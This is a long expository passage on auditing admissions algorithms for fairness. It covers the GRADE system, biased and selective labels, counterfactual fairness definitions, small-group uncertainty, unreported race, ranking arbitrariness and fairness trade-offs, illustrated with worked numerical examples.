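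GRADE's inputs included grades, test scores, research area and the words in recommendation letters. Words such as "best" and "research" predicted admission, while "good" and "programming" predicted rejection. The model also used the faculty's rating of the applicant's previous university as "elite", "good" or "other", and the past odds of admission for applicants from that university. If the committee had undervalued graduates of one university, their low admission rate lowered the scores of later applicants from there.

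In 2013 the department sorted 588 applicants by score into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections. Reviewers had to read only the middle group in full. For the others they checked the score against information the model lacked, such as publications and awards, which took about a fifth as long as a full review. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that GRADE cut the reviewers' work from 549 hours to 145. GRADE's predictions matched 87.1% of the committee's decisions, but predicting rejection for everyone would have matched 84.4%, and the reviewers had seen the scores before deciding.

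Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, criticised GRADE on Twitter on 30 November 2020. The next day, the department announced on Twitter that it no longer used GRADE, citing the potential for such systems to encode bias. GRADE's makers were giving an online talk about it at the time, according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). The university then gave reporters a different reason, saying that changes in the data and software had made the system hard to maintain.

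The department stopped using GRADE in "early 2020", as Texas Standard also reports. Lee and colleagues write that critics successfully argued for ending it, but the criticism in December 2020 came too late to be the cause. Earlier concern about bias may still have contributed.

The makers' main defence was an experiment in which they gave the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. The model assigned these attributes zero weight, and the 2013 paper concludes that the department's decisions "are based on academic merit". Risto Miikkulainen repeated the argument to The Register in 2020, saying that as far as the makers could measure, the process had not added bias. He also said that few techniques for measuring bias existed in 2013.

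Zero weights are weak evidence here. GRADE's training method minimised

prediction error + λ × sum of the absolute weights

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A feature got a weight only if it improved the predictions by more than the penalty cost, and 369 of the 427 features got none. Grades from graduate school were among them, and it seems unlikely that the committee ignored those. Race and gender could also have influenced decisions through features that did get weights. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed suggested that the model might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that recommenders describe women differently from men.

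Steve Rolston, the chair of physics at Maryland, objected that a model trained on a committee's decisions repeats the committee's biases. Miikkulainen replied that GRADE added no bias, which does not answer Rolston's objection. Manish Raghavan, who helped prove one of the theorems on conflicting metrics, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared scores across demographic groups. The department had used gender and ethnicity in its experiment, so it could at least have counted how often applicants from each group were among the 413 likely rejections.

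### Grades and degrees as measures of success

A model trained on students' later grades depends on instructors' judgement instead of the admissions committee's. If instructors mark group B's work down, a model that can tell the groups apart will learn to predict lower grades for B. The predictions will still appear well calibrated to an auditor who checks them against the same grades.

Grade averages also depend on which courses students take. Suppose men and women with the same test score do equally well in every course, averaging 2.9 in strictly graded subjects and 3.3 in leniently graded ones. If 60% of the men and 30% of the women choose the strict subjects, the men will average 3.06 overall and the women 3.18. A prediction equation fitted to both groups together will underpredict the women's grades, so by Cleary's definition the test is biased against women. Comparing students within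 courses would remove the gap. But if the university had steered women away from the strictly graded subjects, the comparison would hide that, just as adjusting for department could hide discrimination at Berkeley.

Graduation depends less on how strictly a subject is graded and more on money, health and family duties. In the example pool, suppose one in six of the people in group B who could finish the degree would leave because they ran out of money. Of B's applicants with a score of 0.9, 75% would then graduate, not 90%. With the single cut-off, the same 600 decisions give these results under the two labels:

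| A / B | Able to finish | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 66% / 54% | 66% / 45% |
| True positive rate | 54.5% / 33.3% | 54.5% / 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 11.8% / 4.3% | 11.8% / 9.1% |
| Success among those admitted | 90% / 90% | 90% / 75% |

Using graduation as the outcome breaks predictive parity and removes most of the gap in false positive rates, but leaves the true positive rates unchanged. If the university retrained its model on graduation, group B's strongest applicants would score 0.75 and still get in. If more than a third of those among them who were able to finish had to leave, the group's strongest applicants would score below 0.6, and all 200 of their places would go to the middle band in group A. With grants, the students who left might have stayed enrolled.

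The graduation label accurately measures who will finish under present conditions, but students who would leave may still be able to do the work. An auditor can repeat the audit with several labels and give more weight to a gap that appears under all of them.

### Outcomes the university never sees

Even with a perfect measure of success, most of the example pool would have no label, because the university sees only how its 600 students do. It can compute their success rate but not the true positive rate, which also depends on how many rejected applicants would have succeeded. It can check calibration only at a score of 0.9.

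Leaving out the rejected applicants always makes the measured equal opportunity gap zero. Everyone left in the data was admitted, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this, using loan applications as its main example.

The auditor could instead fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in those predictions change the result:

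estimated TPR = true TPR × (1 − rejection rate × overprediction ÷ estimated base rate)

Overprediction here is the average amount by which the model's predictions for the group's rejected applicants are too high, so it is negative if they are too low. Suppose the model predicts that 35% of B's rejected applicants would have succeeded, when the true figure is 45%. The group's estimated base rate is then 46%, and its true positive rate appears to be 39.1% instead of 33.3%. Lower predictions would make the university look even fairer, until at 19% group B would appear to have the same true positive rate as A.

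### Why admitted students are unrepresentative

Admitted students have higher scores than the applicant pool, and their scores vary less. This is range restriction, and it weakens the correlation between scores and later results. Let *r* be the correlation among all applicants, and *u* the standard deviation of scores among students divided by the standard deviation among applicants. If the university selects on the score alone, and results rise in a straight line with the same scatter at every score,

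correlation among students = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

With *r* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.5, the correlation among students is 0.35. If another group's scores were less restricted, with *u* = 0.8, its correlation would be 0.51, and an auditor might think the test worked better for that group. In the example pool, the correlation between scores and success is 0.47 among applicants but undefined among students, because all 600 students have the same score.

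Researchers can reverse the formula to recover the correlation among applicants. Under the same assumptions, selection doesn't distort the line that predicts results from scores, so Cleary's comparison of the groups' lines still works.

It can fail when the university also selects on essays, interviews or anything else that is not in the model's data. Suppose the university gives 100 of its 600 places to people who scored 0.6. It recruits 50 from group A as athletes, without regard to academic promise, and picks 50 from group B because they did very well at interview. Of these students, 30 from A (60%) and 45 from B (90%) succeed, so the model appears to underpredict badly for group B. But its score was right for applicants as a whole. Of the other 350 people in B who scored 0.6, only 56% would have succeeded.

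ACT's sample of enrolled students has the same weakness, and enrolment adds another selection, because some people with offers go elsewhere.

### Who would succeed if admitted

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) use *Y*(1) for the outcome that would follow if the university admitted an applicant, and *Y*(0) for the outcome if it rejected them. A rejected applicant might still graduate elsewhere. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same applicant.

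Counterfactual equalised odds uses *Y*(1) in place of the recorded outcome. It has two conditions:

- among applicants who would graduate if admitted, every group has the same admission rate
- among applicants who would not graduate if admitted, every group has the same admission rate

The error rates in the example pool use *Y*(1), so an auditor who counted degrees from any college would get different figures. Suppose that, among rejected applicants who would have succeeded here, 80% of those from group A graduate elsewhere but only 50% of those from group B do, because they have less money. Suppose also that no other rejected applicants graduate. Group A then has 360 graduates among its admitted students and 240 among its rejected applicants, so its true positive rate is 60%. Group B has 180 of each, so its rate is 50%. The gap is 10 points instead of 21 because rejection did more harm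 to group B, preventing more of its members from graduating and so removing them from the calculation.

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, found a similar effect in a simulation of a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. Without a tutor, 40% of the minority students and 20% of the majority would fail. Among students who needed a tutor, the district had been giving one to 60% of the minority and 40% of the majority. The records listed students who passed only because of tutoring as passes, so they looked as if they had never needed help.

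A model that satisfied ordinary equalised odds on those records identified 80% of the students who failed in each group. If half of the students who would otherwise fail passed with tutoring, the formulas imply that the model would identify 66% of the majority students who needed a tutor but 59% of the minority students. Minority students would be slightly worse off than before the district had a model. Mishler and colleagues need to know how students would do without the intervention, whereas a university needs to know how applicants would do with it, but recorded outcomes mislead both for the same reason.

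Counterfactual predictive parity, as Nilforoshan and colleagues apply it, requires that the same share of rejected applicants in every group would have graduated if admitted. In the example pool, the shares are 50% in A and 45% in B, although both groups faced the same cut-off. The counterfactual versions correct the definition of success but do not remove infra-marginality. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that enforcing these versions also almost always leaves a university with fewer graduates and less diversity than it could otherwise have.

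### Estimating the missing outcomes

Without assumptions, an auditor can only bound the true positive rate. The lower bound is the rate if every rejected applicant would have succeeded, and the upper bound is the rate if none would have. In the example pool, the rate is between 37.5% and 100% in group A and between 18.4% and 100% in group B, so either group could have the higher rate.

Even a rough estimate of how the rejected applicants would have done helps a lot. If 40% to 60% of those in each group would have succeeded, the true positive rate is between 50% and 60% in A and between 27% and 36% in B. A's rate is higher unless its rejected applicants would have succeeded at more than 2.7 times the rate of B's, which would be hard to believe if the two groups' files look similar.

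Reweighting gives a single estimate but needs stronger assumptions. The auditor counts some admitted students more heavily so that, together, they resemble the rejected applicants:

weight = share of rejected applicants with that record ÷ share of admitted students with that record

Valdrighi and colleagues use this method, calculating the weights within each group. It works only if decisions depended only on the recorded information and the applicant's group, so it fails if essays that are not in the data swayed officers. The university must also have admitted some people with every kind of record. In the example pool it admitted nobody who scored 0.6, so the formula divides by zero. Valdrighi and colleagues ease this problem by including everyone accepted under earlier policies. A university could use years with a lower cut-off, if similar applicants did equally well in those years.

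Mishler and colleagues combine weights with predicted outcomes in a doubly robust estimator. It can still be accurate if either the model of the decisions or the model of the outcomes is wrong, but not if both are. It cannot correct for bias from information that both models leave out, such as an applicant's essay.

A lottery lets the university estimate how rejected applicants would have done without knowing why officers chose anyone. Suppose the university holds back 100 of its 600 places and fills them by drawing 50 people at random from each group's applicants below the cut-off. It can then estimate the success rate of the rejected applicants in each group to within about 14 percentage points. With these estimates, it can place the true positive rate of the original policy between 48% and 63% in A and between 28% and 42% in B. The university would expect about 42 fewer successes under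 the lottery. The estimates also assume that the people drawn enrol and that the university treats them like other students.

Universities that assign files to readers at random create something close to a lottery by accident if some readers are more lenient than others. The additional applicants whom lenient readers admit show how borderline applicants would do, provided that lenient readers also admit everyone strict readers would have admitted. Applicants just above a cut-off can similarly stand in for those just below it, if nobody could manipulate which side they landed on. Neither comparison shows how applicants far below the cut-off would do, so neither is enough to calculate the full true positive rate.

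Records from other colleges cover more of the rejected applicants, but they measure *Y*(0). To use them in place of *Y*(1), the auditor must assume that applicants would have done equally well at either college. This is doubtful if the other college has easier courses or less money for student support, and the error could differ by group. The auditor can partly check the assumption using students admitted to both colleges. It is more credible if, in every group, those who chose the other college graduate at the same rate as similar students who came here. However, students who had a choice may differ from those who did not.

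## Small groups, unreported race and individual rankings

Even an auditor who knew how every applicant would do could get a misleading result for a small group. A rate measured on a few dozen people varies by chance from one year's applicants to the next, although the model stays the same. For a true positive rate *p* measured on *n* applicants who would succeed, the typical size of this variation is the standard error:

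standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Suppose 40 people in a group would succeed and the model admits 16 of them, or 40%. The standard error is 7.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 55%. Van Busum and Fang counted any gap of more than five points as bias, but an estimate from a group this small is too imprecise for that limit. The margin of error falls to five points at about 370 applicants who would succeed, or about 740 in each group if the auditor has to estimate both rates.

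The whole group has to be even larger. The university that Lee and colleagues studied admitted 5% of its applicants in the test year. If the committee's decision is the label, a group admitted at that rate would need 800 applicants to include 40 positive cases.

### Confidence intervals and unlabelled data

Auditors often compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They draw a random sample from the test data with replacement, recompute the metric, repeat this thousands of times and keep the middle 95% of the results. *Fairness Theatre* did this for a group of 42 students whose gender was unknown. The published rates imply that 18 of them had the positive outcome and the model identified 12. That is a true positive rate of 67%, with an interval from 44% to 88%. One method in the audit raised the rate to 72%, which amounts to one more student identified.

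*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrapping is unreliable for extremely small groups. In Sanchez's study for ACT, five Asian students fell short of a C average, and one model predicted that all five would earn one, a false positive rate of 100%. Every resample of those five students gives the same rate, so the bootstrap interval would have no width. An exact calculation gives an interval of 48% to 100%.

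Checking many groups and metrics also produces false alarms. If an auditor makes 25 independent comparisons at the 95% level and no real gap exists, the chance that at least one looks significant is 72%. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites research in which ordinary sampling variation reversed verdicts. It argues that most methods report the uncertainty but don't help anyone decide whether to correct the model, keep monitoring it, collect more data or do nothing.

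Under a simple rule, the model passes if the entire interval for the gap lies within the tolerance of five points either side of zero, and fails if the entire interval lies outside that range. Otherwise, the audit is undecided. With 40 people in the smaller group, a measured gap of 10 points is compatible with a true gap of zero or of 25 points. The lack of a statistically significant gap is therefore a poor reason to declare a model fair.

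Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, narrow the intervals by using cases without recorded outcomes. Within each group, their method fits a model to the labelled cases that predicts the outcome from the score and other information on file. It then gives every unlabelled case a predicted probability of success, *m*, and computes

estimated true positive rate = sum of *m* over those the model accepts ÷ sum of *m* over everyone

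The estimate converges on the right answer even if the model for *m* has the wrong form, as long as the model's inputs include the score and the accept-or-reject decision. In two health audits, of electronic records and medical images, the method cut the variance by about half, as much as doubling the number of labels would. The same reduction here would lower the standard error from 7.7 points to about 5.5.

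The method assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample, which a university's own students are not. It would suit labels that a university can collect at random. For example, a second committee, unaware of applicants' groups, could judge a random sample of files.

### What combined groups hide

Merging small groups gives narrower intervals, but it can hide the disparity that the auditor is looking for. Suppose that half of each group in the example pool are women and the university equalises admission rates between A and B like this:

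| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 30% |
| Group B | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 30% |
| **Both groups** | **30%** | **30%** | **30%** |

The university satisfies demographic parity by group and by sex, although women in A and men in B are admitted at half the rate of everyone else. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) describes a more extreme case, in which a classifier accepts all Black men and white women and nobody else. An audit by race alone or gender alone would show equal acceptance rates, even though the classifier rejects all Black women.

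Equal rates across all the combinations guarantee equal rates for each attribute, because each group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes. That is a reason to audit the combinations, but *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) points out that their number grows exponentially as attributes are added, and the statistical power disappears. Two sexes, eight racial categories, and yes-or-no answers on low income and on being the first in the family to attend college make 64 combinations. The university that Lee and colleagues studied admitted about 780 applicants in the test year, an average of 12 per combination. With 12 admitted applicants, a true positive rate of 40% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

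Searching the results for the worst-treated subgroup doesn't solve this. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* observes that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup made up of everyone it misclassified. It is better to choose in advance a few combinations where there is some reason to suspect a problem.

### Applicants who do not state their race

A group metric also depends on applicants saying which group they belong to. Suppose 100 of the 400 people in group A who scored 0.9 leave the question blank. These 100 applicants are only 5% of the pool. If the auditor drops them, group A has 300 admissions out of 900 applicants, and the ratio of admission rates rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Group A's true positive rate falls from 54.5% to 47.4%, and its false positive rate falls from 11.8% to 9.1%.

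Predictive parity still holds only if the missing applicants are typical of people with their score. If all 100 of them would succeed, the success rate among A's remaining admitted applicants would be 87% instead of 90%, and the model would appear to overpredict for A.

The auditor could instead keep the 100 people in the data and calculate limits on the ratio of admission rates. The ratio is 0.50 if they all belong to A and 0.82 if they all belong to B, so the university might be far below the four-fifths threshold or just above it.

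Applicants who leave the race question blank are not a random sample. Some students fear that stating their race would hurt their chances at highly selective colleges, according to a summary of research from Penn State. The summary mentions an admissions coach who advises Asian clients to play down their ethnicity. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that one analysis found that students with no recorded race were almost all white or Asian after California banned affirmative action in the 1990s.

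The pattern looks different among College Board test takers. Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard*, linked 12.6 million test takers to enrolment records, and race was unknown for 12.1% of them. The paper's totals imply that about 32% of this group went straight to college, compared with 56% of those whose race was known. An auditor who applied an assumption about non-reporters in one population to another could easily be wrong.

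Non-reporting of race seems to have risen at selective colleges since the 2023 ruling. Higher Education Today's *New Data Highlights Demographic Shifts in College Admissions Prior to Enrollment* (2025) says the Urban Institute found an increase in 2024 across a group of 18 institutions. The Manhattan Institute puts the increase among college students at about two percentage points. At Pomona College in California, the share of students not reporting their race rose from 3.7% to nearly 7% in one year, according to the Defender Network. But Higher Ed Dive reports that the Common App, which about a thousand American colleges use for applications, found no meaningful break from earlier trends in race reporting. These findings can all be right if the increase is concentrated at a small number of selective colleges.

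An increase like Pomona's can make comparisons between classes before and after 2023 misleading. Suppose a class of 1,000 has 100 Black students, and 37 students, none of them Black, don't state their race. Black students make up 10.4% of those who state their race. If 33 more students withhold their race the next year and the class is otherwise the same, the Black share becomes 10.8% if none of the 33 is Black and 7.2% if all of them are. A change of that size could come entirely from how students filled in the form.

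Bloem and colleagues found that the share of under-represented minorities at highly selective colleges fell by four to five percentage points in the first year after the ruling. They counted students of unknown race as non-minority, so minority students who stopped reporting their race would add to the measured decline. To reduce this risk, the researchers used the race students reported to the College Board rather than to colleges, where students have a stronger incentive to withhold it.

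New federal admissions data may not help much. A judge halted its collection at public colleges in 17 states and at 178 private institutions, so any figures released in 2026 are unlikely to be nationally representative, according to IHEP's *What We Can—and Can’t—Learn About College Enrollment Trends*.

### The verdict depends on where the list is cut

Most group metrics describe yes-or-no decisions. To apply them to a ranking, the auditor has to choose a cutoff, and the result depends on where it falls. The table uses the same scores from the example pool throughout, and a lottery decides who gets in when only some applicants with the same score can be admitted.

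| Places | Admitted from A / B | Ratio of admission rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 / 200 | 0.50 | 21 points |
| 1,000 | 600 / 400 | 0.67 | 17 points |
| 1,400 | 800 / 600 | 0.75 | 13 points |
| 1,600 | 867 / 733 | 0.85 | 9 points |

The ranking fails the four-fifths rule at the first three cut-offs and passes at the last. Real admissions offices cut their lists in very different places. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023), the "top" pool based on test scores contained 57% of applicants to a selective university, while the 2024 study by Lee, Harvey and colleagues used the top 20%. Testing at a cut-off also leaves out the order of applicants within each part of the list, which matters if officers fill the class as they read.

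In a ranking, each applicant's result also depends on the other applicants. In the example pool, moving one place from A to B lowers A's admission rate and raises B's, so it narrows the gap twice as much as creating an extra place for B would. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) show in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* that a fixed number of places is a problem for any model trained on past decisions, because whether an applicant got in depended partly on who else applied that year.

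The size of the problem depends on how the school chooses students. If it ranks everyone on one list, a strong newcomer always displaces the same borderline applicant. If it takes half its students by English score and half by mathematics score, whom the newcomer displaces depends on which subject the newcomer is good at. A music programme that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists might respond to one extra cellist by dropping two bassists and admitting a violinist it had rejected.

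Dong and colleagues simulated the published admission rules of 199 New York City high-school programmes on real applicant pools. They trained models on the 2021 pool and tested them on mixtures with more and more applicants from 2022. Accuracy barely fell for rules that used a single list, but fell further for rules that combined several. With several lists, it fell even for the 2021 applicants used in training, because the new competitors changed which of them the rules admitted. So a group's error rates in one year's audit may not hold for the next year's pool, especially at a university that tries to balance its class.

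### A thousand versions of one ranking

The published version of the 2024 study, Lee, Harvey and colleagues, in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, says that the university has replaced test scores with model scores for deciding which applications to read first. The researchers trained their models on 44,293 applications and ranked the other 15,540. Besides removing race, they tried removing the applicant's intended major, and removing all 29 features that applicants cannot control, such as race, sex, family education and type of school. The table describes the top fifth under each model:

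| Share of the top fifth | All features | No race | No major | No uncontrollable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minorities | 53% | 20% | 52% | 15% |
| Low-income | 31% | 26% | 32% | 16% |
| First in family to attend college | 27% | 26% | 29% | 11% |
| Admitted or waitlisted by the university | 47% | 49% | 46% | 46% |

Removing race raised the average test percentile of the top fifth from 97.0 to 97.8, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. Both measures of academic merit improved by small but statistically significant amounts. Lee and colleagues conclude that the change makes the pool less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit. Neither measure shows how well the applicants would do as students, and about a third of applicants in the test-optional years submitted no test score.

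An auditor using only demographic parity, however, would report that the same change greatly improved fairness. With race in the model, about 65% of minority applicants and 11% of other applicants reached the top fifth, a ratio of 0.17. Without it, the rates were about 25% and 19%, a ratio of about 0.8.

The researchers then asked how much an individual's place depended on chance. They resampled the training applications at random, retrained the model and ranked the same test applicants again, 1,000 times for each policy. If an applicant is in the top fifth in *M*<sub>1</sub> of *M* models and outside it in *M*<sub>0</sub>, then

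self-consistency = 1 − 2 × *M*<sub>0</sub> × *M*<sub>1</sub> ÷ (*M* × (*M* − 1))

This is the probability that two randomly chosen models agree about the applicant. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. Lee and colleagues called a result consistent if the probability was at least 0.95, which requires about 97.5% of the models to agree.

| Share of all applicants | All features | No race |
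|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top fifth | 9% | 5% |
| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Neither | 31% | 42% |

More than half of the applicants in the top fifth under any one model are there somewhat arbitrarily, and about three-quarters are when the models don't use race. The threshold for calling a result arbitrary is strict, because an applicant whom 96% of the models put in the top fifth still counts as arbitrary. But applicants who were usually in the top fifth had less consistent results than the rest at every threshold.

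In the preprint, average arbitrariness, which is 1 minus self-consistency, was 39% higher without race than with it. In a mixture of 500 models from each policy, it was 66% higher than under the original policy alone, so the change of policy itself moved many applicants in or out of the top fifth. The study doesn't establish why removing race makes the ranking less stable. Race was probably a strong predictor of the past decisions, and without it more applicants may have scores close to the cut-off.

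Without race in the models, arbitrariness rose for Hispanic, Asian, White and multiracial applicants and for those who did not report their race. It fell slightly for Black applicants, but only because the models more consistently left them out of the top fifth. Combining all under-represented minorities into one category would hide this difference. There were too few Native American and Pacific Islander applicants to detect a significant change.

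The results come from one engineering-focused university, and the data did not include transcripts or recommendation letters. Lee and colleagues also assume that having an application read earlier improves the applicant's chances, but they could not measure by how much.

### Why group metrics miss arbitrary rankings

Admission rates, error rates and success rates depend only on the four counts in each group's confusion matrix. If two applicants from the same group would both succeed, the model can admit either one without changing any count. Exchanging their scores doesn't affect calibration either, because the number of successes at each score stays the same.

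In the example pool, 660 people in group A would succeed. One model could admit 360 of them, and a second could admit the other 300 and only 60 of the first model's 360. The second model could also choose entirely different people from A who would not succeed, and an entirely different 200 from B. The two models would have identical admission rates, error rates and success rates in both groups, but share only 60 of the 600 applicants each admits. Models trained on similar data would overlap far more, but an auditor who looked only at those rates could not tell how much.

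An auditor has to retrain the model and track individual applicants' positions to find the problem. Some arbitrariness is unavoidable when a university has more strong applicants than places, and an open lottery among them might be defensible. A ranking that depends on which old applications happened to be in the training data is harder to defend, because it looks like a judgement of merit. Lee and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions of many models trained on resampled data, which should make each applicant's position more stable.

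However, a stable ranking can still match the university's decisions poorly. The simpler ranking, by mathematics course and test score, gives the same order every time, but the university had admitted or waitlisted only 37% of the applicants in that ranking's top fifth.

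## What happens when a metric decides who is admitted

An auditor who finds that a model admits 54.5% of the group A applicants who would succeed and 33.3% of those in group B has reason to investigate. The gap may come from a biased label, from noisier records for group B or from infra-marginality alone, and the right response depends on the cause. If the university instead requires equal true positive rates, it rules out every policy with a gap, whatever the cause, and admits the best class that the remaining policies allow.

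The first use has had some judicial support. *AI and Holistic Review* (Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues, 2020) recounts that in the 2019 Harvard decision, Judge Burroughs recommended using statistics "as a check on the process" and telling admissions officers about significant racial disparities in their ratings. Most of the mathematical and legal objections are to the second use, which changes who gets in.

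### A college with two aims

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a college that chooses from 100,000 applicants in two racial groups. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their preparation and their scores on an admissions test. One group, called the target group, has fewer opportunities on average, and so weaker preparation and lower scores. The college has a fixed number of places and sees only each applicant's race and test score. Whether applicants graduate depends on their preparation and on whether this college admits them, though those it rejects may graduate elsewhere.

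The college wants graduates and it wants diversity, so the value of admitting an applicant is

value = chance of graduating if admitted + λ if the applicant is in the target group

In the simulation, λ is 1/4, so the college prefers an applicant from the target group to one from the other group whose chance of graduating is up to 25 percentage points higher.

The researchers then imposed five causal definitions of fairness, one at a time, and computed the most valuable policy that satisfied each. Two were the counterfactual versions of equalised odds and predictive parity. The other three were:

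- principal fairness, under which applicants who would fare alike if admitted, and alike if rejected, have the same admission rate in every group
- counterfactual fairness, under which applicants would have the same chance of admission if they had belonged to the other group
- path-specific fairness, which is the same condition limited to the effects of race that the college considers illegitimate, such as the effect of test preparation on scores

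For each of the five policies, the college could have chosen another that produced more graduates and admitted more people from the target group. Anyone who valued either aim and had nothing against the other would prefer that alternative, whatever the value of λ.

The simulation assumes that everyone who gets an offer enrols and that nobody's graduation depends on who else is in the class. The second assumption leaves out any benefit students get from diversity. To compute the policies, the college has to know how likely each applicant is to graduate if admitted. For some definitions of fairness, it also has to know how applicants would have scored as members of the other group.

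### Why the constrained policies do worse

A college with these two aims does best by admitting the strongest applicants in each group first, so the best policies set one cut-off for each group.

A policy that sets one cut-off for each group can rarely satisfy counterfactual equalised odds. For any cut-off in group A, only one cut-off in group B gives the same admission rate among applicants who would graduate, and the number of places then determines both. Those cut-offs usually don't equalise the rates among applicants who would not graduate, which the metric also requires. In the example pool, meeting both requirements meant rejecting strong applicants from A while admitting weaker ones from the same group.

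Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every possible distribution of applicants, meaning that a distribution chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem covers counterfactual equalised odds, principal fairness and path-specific fairness, and a corollary covers ordinary equalised odds. For counterfactual predictive parity, which is less demanding, they prove it only when applicants' chances of graduating follow certain standard curves and the target group's average chance is lower.

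The theorem does not give the size of the loss. In the example pool the loss is modest, because under equalised odds the university admits nine fewer students from B and has four fewer successes than it could have had. The theorem also does not cover demographic parity or equal opportunity, which each impose a single condition. In the example pool, separate cut-offs for each group can satisfy either metric, and no other policy does better on both aims. Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference*, reused the simulated college and found something similar. One of the best policies had "treatment parity", apparently their term for equal admission rates, but none had predictive parity.

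The theorem also applies only to people who care about the two totals and agree on how to rank applicants within each group. Members of real committees often disagree about that ranking. Nor does the theorem cover someone who thinks equally promising applicants are owed an equal chance, even if that lowers both totals.

### The definition that requires a lottery

Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness both require the simulated college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, regardless of score or race.

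Suppose the university in the example pool admits everyone in group A who scored 0.9. If those people had grown up in group B, some might still have scored 0.9, but others would have scored 0.6 and a few 0.3. To keep their chance of admission at 100%, the university would have to admit everyone in B with any of those scores. But then everyone in A would have been admitted had they grown up in B, so the university would have to admit all of A as well. It can't, because it has 600 places for 2,000 people. The same reasoning applies to whichever applicants have the highest chance of admission, even if that chance is below 100%, so the only policy left that fills the places is a lottery with a 30% chance for everyone.

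The lottery would produce 360 successes, against 510 if the university took the 300 strongest applicants from each group.

The proof assumes that, for any two scores, some applicants with the first would have had the second if their race were different. If race instead changed everyone's score by the same number of points, the college could satisfy the definition by using two cut-offs that far apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think the real effects of race vary too much for that. Adding other information can produce odder results. For example, if applicants' ages were also recorded, and race had no effect on age, the college could select applicants by age but still not by test score.

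Besides leading to a lottery, the definition is hard to apply because someone has to specify what it would mean to change a person's race. Experiments with job applications avoid this problem by changing only the applicant's name, which affects how the employer perceives the applicant but doesn't change the applicant's life.

### Choosing among the best trade-offs

The alternative is to put the aims into the objective and leave the metric out of the rules. Petersen and Novick recommended much the same in 1976. The university works out the best trade-offs available, meaning the policies that cannot improve on one aim without losing on the other, and chooses one. In the example pool, if *n* is the number of students from group B and is between 200 and 600, these policies give

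expected successes = 540 − 0.3 × (*n* − 200)

The university can admit 200 students from B and have 540 successes, admit 300 and have 510, or admit 400 and have 480. A committee can debate these options without knowing what a false positive rate is.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extend the idea by treating a fairness metric as one of the aims. A university could then try to narrow the gap in true positive rates without having to eliminate it. They prove that, for a wide class of metrics, the best trade-offs between fairness and the decision-maker's own goal always use group-specific cut-offs. To find these trade-offs, the university needs only the distribution of success probabilities in each group. The best trade-offs don't depend on the kind of model or the stage at which it is corrected, so an auditor can use them to judge how far any system falls short.

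Some of those cut-offs are reversed, so a college admits applicants below a certain probability of success and rejects those above it. This can happen when the metric measures how much a decision benefits people. If weaker applicants gain more from a place, admitting them may be the most efficient way to raise their group's average benefit. A college that makes a metric its aim may therefore still reject a group's strongest applicants. The simulated college would never do this, because it counts how many people it admits from the target group, not how much they gain.

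Enouen and colleagues propose comparing each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate it would have if the college did not exist. Many of the best trade-offs satisfy this "no-worse-off" metric, so the college can meet it without adopting a policy that is worse on both aims. For the same reason, the metric gives little help in choosing among those trade-offs.

Another proposal avoids taking places from anyone. Lee (2025), in *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions*, would fill the regular places by test score alone, then add places for disadvantaged applicants who come close. The adjustment is

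corrected score = test score + α × (0.5 − *S*)

where *S* is the applicant's rank in the national distribution of family background, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest. Applicants from the poorer half get an extra place if their corrected score reaches the regular cut-off. Lee tried this on the mathematics scores of 6,377 Korean 15-year-olds, with the cut-off at the top 10%. With α at 5, 10 or 15, it added between four and nine students to about 640.

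The effect is small because the adjustment is small. Even at the highest setting, the poorest student gains 7.5 points, while a one-standard-deviation difference in family background is associated with a gap of several dozen points. The extra places also cost money, and a university that could afford nine more students could have admitted the next nine on the list. Still, α is a single published number, which makes it easier to dispute than an admissions reader's unstated sympathy for an applicant.

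### Weights, biased records and hidden motives

Someone has to choose α or λ, and a small change in a weight can have a large effect. In the example pool, any λ below 0.3 leaves the single cut-off in place, and the university admits 200 students from group B. At any λ slightly above 0.3, an applicant from B with a score of 0.6 ranks above one from A with 0.9, so all 600 places go to group B. No fixed weight reliably produces a class with 300 students from each group. Real scores take more distinct values, so the jump would be less abrupt, but a committee that chose a weight without seeing the resulting class could still get a very different class from the one it expected. It would do better to choose from the list of outcomes, or to use a weight that falls as the number of students admitted from the group rises.

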